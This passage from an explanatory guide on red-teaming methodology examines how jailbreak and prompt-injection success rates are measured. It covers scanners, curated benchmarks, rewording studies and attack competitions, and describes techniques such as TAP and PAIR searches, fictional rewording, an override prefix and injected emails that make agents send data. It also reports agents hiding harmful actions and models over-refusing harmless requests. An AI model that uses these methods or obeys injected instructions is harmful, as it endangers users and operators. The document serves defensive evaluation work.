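Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* includes a sample run of PyRIT's version. The run used one encoding and capped the dataset at one item, yet it produced 21 results, 20 of them encoded. Its overall success rate of 90% comes from many variations on almost the same test.

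Adding a family of probes can also change the overall success rate even when the system stays the same. In Ben's original scan, 40 of 500 prompts succeeded, or 8%. If he adds the 1,200 encoding prompts and 12 of them succeed, the overall rate falls to 52 in 1,700, or about 3%. If 300 succeed, it rises to 340 in 1,700, or 20%.

### What an average across probe families hides

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used garak to test whether models trained to reason step by step before answering are easier to attack. They compared three reasoning models with three similar models that answer directly, one pair each from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. Across 35 probes, the average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others, which suggests that reasoning helps slightly, although the results by category are less consistent.

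| Category | Probes | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Machine-optimised suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (malicious code for web pages) | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

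The reasoning models did worse in four categories and better in three. Role-play accounts for nearly half the probes, so it influences the average almost as much as the other six categories together. Weighting each category equally reverses the order, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Weighting each probe equally but leaving out the four cross-site scripting probes puts both groups at about 49%. The right weights depend on how often attackers use each kind of attack, which garak's probe counts don't show.

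The category averages also hide differences between model pairs. TAP prompts succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek's reasoning model and 3.7% against its non-reasoning counterpart. In the Llama pair, they succeeded less often against the reasoning model (25.9%) than against its counterpart (48.1%). The Llama models differ in more than reasoning, though, since one is Meta's 70-billion-parameter model and the other is NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter derivative.

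All six TAP rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each model gave 27 replies, perhaps to nine prompts sent three times each. A search that adapted to each model would be unlikely to produce the same number of replies for all six, so the probe probably replayed prompts saved from an earlier TAP search. If so, the high rates for two of the reasoning models show that they are vulnerable to those particular prompts, and a live TAP search might rank the models differently.

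### When the detector is wrong

A detector judges thousands of replies, and early ones made many mistakes. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran about 5,000 prompts from four scanners against four models. The scanners were garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval (which focuses on insecure code) and Giskard (which can tailor its prompts to a description of the target). The researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. garak's margin of error reached 26%, which they equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, which used a language model to judge replies, had the lowest margin of error.

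Brokman and colleagues also found that scanners relying on stock prompts had the highest attack success rates. The rates for garak ranged from about 20% to nearly 70%, depending on the category. But each scanner's attacks were scored by its own detector, and garak had both the highest success rates and the largest error. The comparison is therefore better evidence about detectors than about which scanner's attacks work best. It also dates from late 2024, when garak was at version 0.9.

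Detector errors distort measured success rates most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose that 2% of attacks actually succeed on one model and 4% on another, and that a detector catches 80% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures. The expected measured rates are then 6.5% for the first model and 8.0% for the second. False alarms make up most of both figures, so the twofold difference looks small. The detector may also make different mistakes on each model, as in the earlier example, which can reverse their ranking.

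DeepSeek's reasoning model prints its reasoning along with its answer. A detector that searches the whole output for a forbidden string could register a hit when the model quotes the string while deciding to refuse. Krishna and colleagues found a three-point gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, which is small enough for such errors to matter.

The developers of garak now test some of its detectors against replies labelled by people and language models. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines two main measures: precision, the share of flagged replies that are real hits, and recall, the share of real hits that the detector flags. Simple detectors can have poor recall. For example, one looks for the marker "[DAN]" and misses any reply that gives the forbidden answer without it. When a detector has no test results, garak calculates confidence intervals as if it made no mistakes.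 With thousands of replies, the interval can then be narrow even if the detector is unreliable.

### Replayed and adaptive attacks in one study

A study from June 2026 ran both replayed and adaptive attacks through the same framework. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with HackAgent, an open-source framework from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacks started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Where an attack needed a model to write prompts, Franco used an open-weight model that no longer refuses harmful requests. There were four families of attack:

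- H4RM3L puts each request into six fixed disguises, such as Base64 or role-play.
- PAP rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, for instance by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback from the target.
- PAIR reads the target's refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again.
- TAP searches a tree of prompts, in this case up to three steps deep.

A fast scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks. Three models from different companies then judged the flagged replies, and Franco counted an attack as successful if at least two confirmed it. One of the three confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it saw, so a vote from either of the others was usually enough. In a later revision, Franco used five judges and required four votes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded under each rule.

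| Family | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8, 2 of 3 votes | Opus 4.8, 4 of 5 votes | Fable 5, 2 of 3 votes | Fable 5, 4 of 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H4RM3L | No | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| PAP | No | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% |
| PAIR | Yes | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% |
| TAP | Yes | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% |

The PAIR tests covered only some of the requests, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, so the two models' PAIR rates are only roughly comparable.

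Under the stricter rule, TAP succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 50 times as often as H4RM3L's fixed disguises. Part of that gap arises because a TAP attempt is a whole search, while an H4RM3L attempt is one prompt in one disguise. The fixed disguises had 80 successes, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1%. Counted by request, TAP still succeeded at least eight times as often.

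An overall average would depend mostly on how many stock prompts the tester included. Without H4RM3L, the pooled success rate against Opus 4.8 is 6.2%. Adding H4RM3L, which supplied 70% of all attempts, reduces it to 2.0%.

Franco concludes that disguising a request no longer works on its own as an attack on frontier models. The results support this for the six disguises tested, but others may still work. Most of the expert jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty and the government institutes used ciphers.

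Of the 477 TAP successes against Fable 5 under the original rule, 247 came at the first step. Franco infers that attackers get diminishing returns from longer searches, although a search limited to three steps cannot show what an attacker would find after a hundred. The result also makes it less clear how much the feedback contributed. In standard TAP, the attacker model writes its first prompts before it has seen any reply, so just over half of the successes may have come from fresh wording, without any adaptation to the target.

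The revised study supports that reading. It added a newer model, Fable 5.1, against which PAP, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback, succeeded in 7.6% of attempts. That is nearly as often as TAP, which uses a search and succeeded in 8.8%.

The voting rule also affects which model looks weaker. If one of five judges is enough to count an attack as successful, TAP and PAP attacks taken together succeed 10.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against Fable 5.1. If all five judges must agree, the rates are 1.4% and 4.1%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

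Franco also read a sample of the confirmed successes against Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the replies began like a refusal but then supplied the requested material. A detector that only looked for refusal phrases would count these as failed attacks. Even the five-judge rates may be too low, because the judges were never given the successes that the fast scorer missed, and no one has checked a large sample by hand.

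Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in the TAP results comes largely from empty replies. Across the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5 returned no text 44% of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply is still a failed attack, so the lower rate of 5.0% fairly describes Fable 5 as tested. A service that returns fewer empty replies may not have the same protection.

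### What frameworks are good for

A framework makes a test easy to repeat and check. The garak log records the model settings, every prompt and reply, and the scores, so someone else can examine a surprising result. Frameworks also cover more types of attack than most testers could assemble alone, and they take little time and labor to run. Franco's campaign, for example, took days and used no human expert to write attacks.

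These qualities suit regression testing, in which developers rerun the same tests after every change to catch new or returning weaknesses. PAP's success rate was 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1, and a developer would want to know about an increase of that size before release. But Franco switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests, so some of the increase may be due to a stronger attacker. A regression test needs the same framework version, settings, attacker model and judge each time. garak prints a checksum with its single score to help users tell when two runs are not comparable.

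Stock prompts also become less useful as regression tests over time. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers learn to handle the prompts in a public set, sometimes because the prompts end up in training data. Scores then keep improving while the set represents less of what attackers do. Testers can still use stock prompts to detect the return of an old weakness, but they need new prompts to find new weaknesses.

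A clean scan is easy to overinterpret. If all 1,200 of Ben's encoding prompts fail, a standard statistical rule would put the true success rate below about 0.25% with 95% confidence, but only if the prompts were independent tests. They share four templates, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent tests. According to Giskard's documentation, a scan with no findings means only that the generated scenarios did not break the user's agent.

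Scanners don't examine every kind of failure. Derczynski and colleagues note that garak does not test the surrounding system, such as whether its access controls are adequate. The Cloud Security Alliance's hands-on evaluation, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, found PyRIT strong at automating and logging conversations, but limited at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long tasks. Such a scan could miss an attack that plants a false instruction in an agent's memory and takes effect days later.

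## Using curated academic sets

Anna's list of 50 plain requests is a small version of a curated academic set. Researchers decide which harms matter, write or borrow a request for each, and discard requests that would make poor tests. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT recur throughout jailbreak research. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or sets derived from them. All four sets are mainly lists of requests, so a tester still has to add the attacks.

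### Where the requests came from

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced AdvBench, which has two parts. In the lesser-known part, the attacker has to make a model output one of 500 harmful strings exactly. The other part is a list of plain instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply with one counts as a success. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a language model generated these instructions, and some of them make little sense. One seems to be based on the mistaken idea that eco-terrorists are people who terrorise the environment.

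Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 behaviours in *HarmBench* by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Of these, 200 are standard requests of a sentence or two, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 are "contextual", meaning they come with a passage of text for the model to work on. The researchers removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, such as a request for encryption code, because developers would not want to block those. They also wanted some requests that a search engine could not satisfy. One researcher found answers on Google to half of 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 contextual behaviours from HarmBench.

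*JailbreakBench* is smaller, with ten behaviours in each of ten categories. It pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so a model that refuses both is reacting to the topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations.

StrongREJECT went through the harshest filter. Souly and colleagues pooled 1,311 prompts from seven earlier sources and then

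- dropped whole categories, such as lobbying, that models almost always answer;
- removed near-duplicates;
- removed every prompt that any of nine well-known models answered;
- sorted the rest into six categories of harm;
- read what remained and rejected prompts that were vague, unanswerable or dangerous to answer in public.

The researchers kept only 92 prompts, or 7%. One faulty prompt they cite is a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms listed. They added 221 new prompts and required that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. This requirement makes replies easy to check and safe to publish, but it is the opposite of what HarmBench's researchers wanted from their contextual behaviours.

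Removing every prompt that a model answered also makes a low score likely when the set is used to test that model. GPT-4o was one of the nine models, and when Golchin and Wetter sent a version of it StrongREJECT prompts in their original wording, none succeeded. That result is weak evidence of GPT-4o's safety. If Anna tried 60 requests on the chatbot, threw away the ten it answered and reported on the other 50, her success rate would be close to zero regardless of how the chatbot treated real customers.

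### Four sets with one family tree

The sets borrow from one another, as the table shows.

| Set | Requests | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | A language model |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 | Its researchers, who modelled the 200 standard requests on AdvBench and a 2023 contest set |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the same contest set |
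| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | 221 new, 25 from AdvBench, 67 from six other sources |

If a model refuses nearly everything in all four sets, that is weaker evidence of robustness than four independent results would be. Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 45 come from the older sets, so its result partly repeats theirs. Two of the AdvBench researchers also worked on HarmBench. Even the new requests mostly have the same form, a sentence or two that names a harm and asks for help with it. The researchers also chose many of them because models refuse them. A weakness in that form of test would affect all four results in the same way. Agreement among the sets still makes it less likely that the result depends on a few odd requests. A tester who wants stronger confirmation needs attacks from people who worked differently, such as contestants or forum users.

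Borrowed and new requests can also give different results. In *JailbreakBench*, the automated attack PAIR succeeded against Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, on 37 of the 45 borrowed requests (82%) but only 32 of the 55 new ones (58%). The researchers think this is because the two groups contain different mixes of harms. The gap was much smaller against GPT-4 (38% versus 31%).

### An injection set built from a template

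Researchers have curated sets for prompt injection too. To build *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) searched a published list of 330 agent tools and found 17 that return text an outsider could have written, such as product reviews, emails and shared notes. For each tool, GPT-4 drafted a user request and a matching tool response with a gap for the attack. GPT-4 also drafted 62 attacker instructions, of which 30 cause direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. About 30% of the drafts left out a detail the agent needed, such as the currency for a sale. An agent that stopped to ask for it would have looked secure, so the researchers filled in the details by hand.

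Putting every instruction into every gap gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 test cases. As in Ben's encoding scan, the total overstates the variety, because each of the 62 instructions appears word for word in 17 places. The wording is also bare; a review of a dentist, for example, consists entirely of an order to book an appointment. The set can show which tools and actions put an agent at risk, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would handle an injection carefully written to fit its surroundings.

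The researchers ran all the cases again with the same prefix before every instruction, an emphatic order to ignore everything that came before. The attacks' success rate rose from 23.6% to 47.0% on an agent that used GPT-4, but fell from 11.4% to 3.4% on one that used Anthropic's Claude 2. These rates exclude replies in an unusable format. The Claude 2 agent was the only one of the 20 in the main results whose rate fell, probably because the prefix made the attack easier for the model to recognize. A tester who ran only the version with the prefix would have found a success rate for Claude 2 less than a third as high as without it.

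### Requests that announce their own malice

Many requests in the academic sets contain equally obvious signs. Golchin and Wetter found that the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench include "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". Someone planning identity theft has little reason to use such explicit wording. At the bookshop, a blunt request would be "Reveal the protected ending so I can ruin the book for everyone." A more cunning customer might ask which characters the book club should expect to meet in the sequel. If the chatbot refuses the first request and answers the second, a list of blunt requests measures whether it recognises alarming words, not whether it protects endings.

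In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on HarmBench's contextual behaviours than on its standard ones, even though the contextual ones could do more harm. One contextual behaviour supplies a voter's profile and asks for a personalised email claiming election fraud. Such a request may resemble ordinary office work, which could explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this. The models they used are also long out of date.

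The other result is that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. JailbreakBench acknowledges that some of these requests are borderline. Still, a model that refuses most harmless questions on a sensitive topic will score well on harmful ones even if it can't tell the two apart.

### The Intent Laundering experiment

Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, tested the effect of wording directly by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests, guided by eight examples they had written by hand. Each rewrite replaced alarming words with neutral ones or with descriptions. It also moved the request out of the real world, for instance into a game, with invented stand-ins for real people and institutions. The rewrites were meant to keep the malicious aim and all relevant details.

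The researchers first removed near-duplicates, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. They used all 200 of HarmBench's standard behaviours and the 288 StrongREJECT prompts that do not come from AdvBench. Then they sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Sonnet 4 for StrongREJECT) and several open-weight models.

GPT-5.1 was also the judge. GPT-4o described the harm at stake in each original request, and GPT-5.1 used that description to rate each reply to a rewritten request on two five-point scales, for how unsafe it was and how well its details would carry over to the real world. The attack counted as a success only if the reply fell in the top three grades on both scales. GPT-5.1 rated replies to the original requests only on the safety scale, because they needed no carrying over. The table gives the average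 success rate across the ten models.

| Set | Original wording | After one rewrite | After the final rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (third) |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (fifth) |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (fourth) |

The last column shows results for a stronger attacker. Whenever a rewrite failed, GPT-5.1 received the failed versions and wrote another, so each request could have several attempts. The middle column shows results for one attempt per request, which makes it the fairer comparison with the original wording.

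The increase was large for every model, and it changed which models looked safest. On HarmBench's original requests, GPT-4o tied for the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Grok 4 had the highest, at 36%. After one rewrite, GPT-4o had the highest rate of the ten models, at 89%, compared with 80% for Grok 4.

### Does a fictional request do the same harm?

A request about an invented world preserves the harm only if the answer also works in the real one. A customer who asks the bookshop's chatbot how a story "very like" the bestseller might end learns the real ending only if the invented one matches it. Golchin and Wetter relied on the judge to mark down any reply that no longer served the original aim, and did not separately check that each rewritten request was equivalent to its original.

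In every round, the judge rated an average of at least 98% of the replies it considered unsafe as practical too. Three human experts also labelled 100 replies, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 90% of them for safety and 94% for practicality. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because if nearly all the replies were practical, a judge that called every reply practical would also agree with the experts most of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality, so these judgements are hard even for people. It would also have been better to use different models for rewriting and judging, since GPT-5.1 may be too likely to judge that its own rewrites kept their meaning. These problems could explain only a small part of the rise in the success rate from 4% to 88%. Even if a tenth of all the replies were false successes,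 the rate on AdvBench after one rewrite would still be nearly 80%.

A more serious objection is that the rewriting may have changed how a sensible model should respond. HarmBench's researchers took care to remove requests with innocent uses, but game designers and novelists have innocent reasons to ask neutrally worded questions about a game world. Some answers may also give an attacker little more than a search engine would, as with half of the AdvBench requests that the HarmBench researcher tried on Google. But some replies are plainly usable. Golchin and Wetter find that one of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, nominally about a fictional world, matches the methods of real disinformation campaigns in nine respects. The success rates probably mix serious failures with answers that many developers would allow, and the study does not show in what proportion.

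The experiment also cannot show whether the neutral vocabulary or the fictional game world mattered. Fiction and role-play are among the oldest jailbreak techniques, so the game world may have raised the success rate more than the vocabulary did. Golchin and Wetter also count real people and institutions as alarming cues, so for them a fictional setting is part of removing cues. Separating the effects would require four versions of each request, combining blunt or neutral wording with a real or fictional setting. If neutral wording alone raised the success rate to 80%, the case against the academic sets would be much stronger.

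The study's claim about real attackers has less support. Golchin and Wetter say that even people with minimal skill rarely write prompts as blunt as those in the academic sets, but they collected no real attacks to compare. Many of the opportunists described earlier paste a known template around a request that may well be blunt. The experiment shows that a model's score depends heavily on wording, but not which wording attackers choose.

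Newer models may also resist rewriting better. In Franco's tests, single persuasive rewrites rarely worked on three Anthropic models from 2026. But Golchin and Wetter's rewrites changed the setting instead of using persuasion, and Franco's rule for counting a success was stricter, so the results don't show how the same models would handle Golchin and Wetter's rewrites.

### Training on public test items

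Anyone, including the developers of the tested models, can download the academic sets. Training on them can make a model safer, and *JailbreakBench* published its attack strings partly for that purpose. But it can also inflate the model's score, as with stock prompts. To limit this, Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's behaviours for development and forbade users to tune attacks or defences on the other 410, or on anything with the same meaning. The rule depends on trust, because outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data.

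Most of the evidence that developers respond to publication is about attack strings. The suffix attack GCG succeeded on 47% of JailbreakBench's requests to GPT-3.5. After releasing the strings, the researchers retested them in June 2024 and found that the success rate on OpenAI's models had fallen to about 5%. They attribute the fall to safety patches, which is a reasonable inference from the timing, though they had no confirmation from OpenAI. GCG suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on GPT-4o, which leads Souly and colleagues to suspect that developers trained newer models to resist them.

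Mazeika and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on GCG attacks, which they kept updating as the model learned. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a Llama 2 model of the same size. The training helped less against dissimilar attacks such as PAIR and TAP. A developer who trained against one published attack could therefore report an excellent score on that attack and still have a model that other attacks break easily.

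Evidence that developers train on the requests themselves is weaker. JailbreakBench allows a rough check because it contains both AdvBench requests and new ones, and a model trained to refuse AdvBench's requests should resist attacks better on those. But the PAIR attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 89% of the 18 AdvBench requests and 65% of the 55 new ones. The two sets are small and contain different mixes of harms, so this result doesn't rule out training on AdvBench, but it doesn't suggest it either.

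Golchin and Wetter argue that developers' own training and internal tests probably rely on the same alarming cues as the public sets. They point out that rewriting worked on all ten models, whose developers had reported them to be reasonably safe. Their claim remains unproven, because a model could learn to refuse blunt requests from any collection of blunt examples, without ever seeing AdvBench. A better test would compare published requests with new ones that are equally blunt and ask for the same kinds of harm. If a model refused the published ones noticeably more often, the most likely explanation would be that it was trained on them.

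### The case for curation

Despite these faults, curated sets solve problems that other sources of attacks leave open, including how to compare results across studies. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. The maximum length of the model's reply, a setting most researchers had overlooked, could change the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that length and the list of behaviours, so its researchers could compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Nobody could have established this by collecting results from papers that each used a different test.

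Much of the work of checking judges also comes from the papers that introduced these sets. JailbreakBench compared six judges with expert labels on 300 replies. A rule that looks for refusal phrases agreed with the labels 56% of the time, and a well-instructed Llama 3 model agreed 91% of the time. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, looking for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's own judge was off by about 0.01.

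Souly and colleagues traced much of the difference to jailbreaks' tendency to make a model's answers worse. They wrapped ordinary exam questions in 37 jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks best at avoiding refusals tended to lower its score. An attacker who gets past a refusal may therefore receive a poor answer, which a judge that checks only for refusals would count as a full success.

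Validated judges can still measure different things. HarmBench counts faulty malware as a success because the model tried to write it, while StrongREJECT gives credit only for specific, convincing help. The same reply can succeed under one and fail under the other, so their success rates are not comparable even when the requests are alike.

Curation also lets testers cover rare harms. Almost none of the injections found on the web try to steal data, but 32 of Zhan and colleagues' 62 instructions do. HarmBench has a whole category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A tester who sampled ordinary traffic might wait months to collect enough of these requests.

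Testers can reword a set's prompts while keeping its behaviours and judge. Anna could keep her 50 novels and ask for each ending the way a book club organiser or a reviewer on a deadline would. She should also keep the blunt versions, since some customers will be blunt, and report the success rates for the blunt and reworded prompts separately.

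## Using attacks from public competitions

Anna can think of perhaps a dozen ways to ask the bookshop's chatbot for an ending. If the bookshop offered a prize for every ending someone extracted, it might collect thousands of ways in a week, including many its staff would not have invented. Chloe's 200 attacks came from such a contest. Contestants work much like skilled, persistent attackers, but they write whatever the rules reward. Anyone who reuses their attacks needs to know what counted as a win, what the contestants could see and which attempts the organisers kept.

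### How the rules shape the attacks

The early contests set goals that a program can check, such as HackAPrompt's fixed phrase and Gandalf's password. In Tensor Trust, another game from 2023, players break into one another's accounts by getting a model to say the words that grant access. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Gandalf labels its own data by having players type the password they have found into a separate box, where only the right one opens the next level. This method catches successes that a search of the replies would miss, such as a password spelled backwards. However, the label covers everything a player tried on that level. The player may have pieced the password together from several replies, so the last prompt is not always a working attack by itself.

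Levels affect who writes the attacks. For five weeks in late 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran Gandalf as an experiment with 15,448 players, who sent 279,675 prompts. Players had to beat a weakly defended chatbot, then three stronger defences in random order, and finally all three defences at once. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each defence separately, yet only 3% to 6% of them beat the combination, depending on the type of chatbot. A random group of players would probably have done worse. A dataset that pools all the levels therefore mixes beginners' attempts at easy targets with experts' attempts at hard ones.

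Prize rules affect how often contestants reuse an attack. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists $10,000 in prizes for the top four teams in a contest to attack an email assistant. Microsoft awarded more points for harder levels and counted each level once, so a team gained nothing by solving the same level again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025, whose $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and being first. Those rules gave a contestant with one good attack a reason to try it on every model and in every scenario.

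Feedback determines what contestants can learn from a failed attack. Gandalf's players read the chatbot's replies, while contestants in LLMail-Inject never saw the assistant's reply and learned only which steps their email had passed. A later version of Gandalf, called Agent Breaker, also scored each attack from 0 to 100, so players could improve an attack a few points at a time. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) explain that they did not use language-model judges for this scoring because players might have attacked the judge instead of the task.

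### An email assistant under attack

The task in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real data theft than a password game is. Contestants attacked a simulated assistant that summarises a user's emails and can also send them. They had to write an email that made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. On the hardest of four levels, the email had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send that. Microsoft has since disclosed a vulnerability to email-based injection in its Copilot assistant.

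Each attack had to get through several steps. On two of the levels, search software chose the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so the attacker's email had to be among them. In most versions of the task, the email then had to evade a detector. Finally, the model had to use its email tool with the right address and content. Contestants knew how each defence worked, but not the assistant's instructions or the exact name of the tool.

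The contest drew 839 participants over two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. They made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. Many of the repeats probably came from teams sending the same email to several of the 64 combinations of level, model and defence.

In the first round, search software passed about 362,000 emails to the next step. The table shows what happened to them. The organisers recorded what the model did even when a defence had flagged the email.

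| Outcome | Email not detected | Email detected |
|---|---|---|
| All emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model used the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was right too | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails in the last row that escaped detection counted as wins, which is 0.8% of all first-round submissions. Without the detection requirement, about 6.6% of those submissions would have succeeded. The model used the tool for 19% of the detected emails but 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues infer that wording that evades a detector tends to work less well on the model.

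The researchers also argue that the share of successful submissions is a poor way to compare defences, because it depends on where teams did their experimenting. A team might send hundreds of failed emails to one level and then solve the next at once with what it had learned. They prefer the team success rate:

team success rate = teams that solved a level / teams that attempted it

On the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language-model judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. Two defences with the same team success rate can take very different numbers of attempts to beat. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 submissions to beat the classifier and 506 to beat the judge. These averages leave out the teams that gave up, and the number of submissions varied so widely between teams that a few very persistent ones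 may account for much of the difference.

The success rate in the Agent Red Teaming challenge also depends on what is counted. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which can contain many attempts. That average combines a rate of 5.7% for direct attacks with 27.1% for indirect ones, so a contest with more indirect scenarios would have produced a higher average from the same models.

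### What attackers could see in the Arena

Dziemian and colleagues built the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena around 41 scenarios. In 18 of them an agent uses tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it works on software, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those succeeded.

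Contestants knew much more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the place where their text would appear, including which tools the agent had used. They also knew which action they had to cause, and they saw the agent's response to each attempt. But they controlled only one passage, such as a product review or a comment in a file. They also did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models different random names for each contestant.

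Because of this generous access, Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The bound holds only for attackers with similar skill and time, because a better-funded team could do more, even with less information. The organisers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models and asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, so the results do not directly describe finished products.

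An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the other conditions for success in only about half of those cases, so its success rate was 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5%, and its reply met the conditions in about 24% of the cases in which it took the action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant to an operator who would be harmed whether or not the user noticed.

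### Three success rates for one model

Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the Arena, but three correct figures give very different impressions of how robust it was.

| Figure | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 60 of 12,000 attempts | How often a contestant's attempt succeeded |
| 35% | 13 of 37 behaviours | How many harmful goals contestants reached at least once |
| 2.5% | About 67 of 2,679 replayed attacks | How often an attack that had beaten some model worked on Opus 4.5 |

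The 0.5% includes every clumsy first try and attempts by people still learning what the scenario required. It is a fair estimate of the risk from one more attempt by the same mix of contestants, but a poor guide to what a patient attacker can eventually achieve.

The 35% figure is a better measure for that question, because it counts a behaviour as broken if anyone succeeded once during the main rounds. It leaves out four behaviours that the organisers used in a pilot. The 12,000 attempts work out at about 324 per behaviour. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect contestants to break 1 − 0.995³²⁴, or about 80%, of the behaviours, which is nearly 30 of the 37. They broke only 13, so the successes were concentrated on certain tasks. An operator therefore faces a higher risk than 0.5% suggests if its agent performs one of those tasks, and may face a lower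 risk otherwise.

To get the 2.5% figure, the researchers collected attacks that had succeeded against any of the models and tried each one once on Opus 4.5. Since these attacks had already worked at least once, it is not surprising that they did better than the average attempt. The collection also included 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 itself. At least half of those worked again, accounting for at least 22 of the 67 successes. Without those 44 attacks, the rate would be no more than about 1.7%, which is a better estimate of how well attacks on other models transfer to Opus 4.5.

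Which model looks weakest can also depend on whether the success rate comes from live attempts or replayed attacks. Live attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but replayed attacks succeeded more often against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%).

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used stronger attacks. A single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, and the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would be 38% and 99%, so in this test too, some goals were much harder to reach than others.

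### Later rounds in 2026

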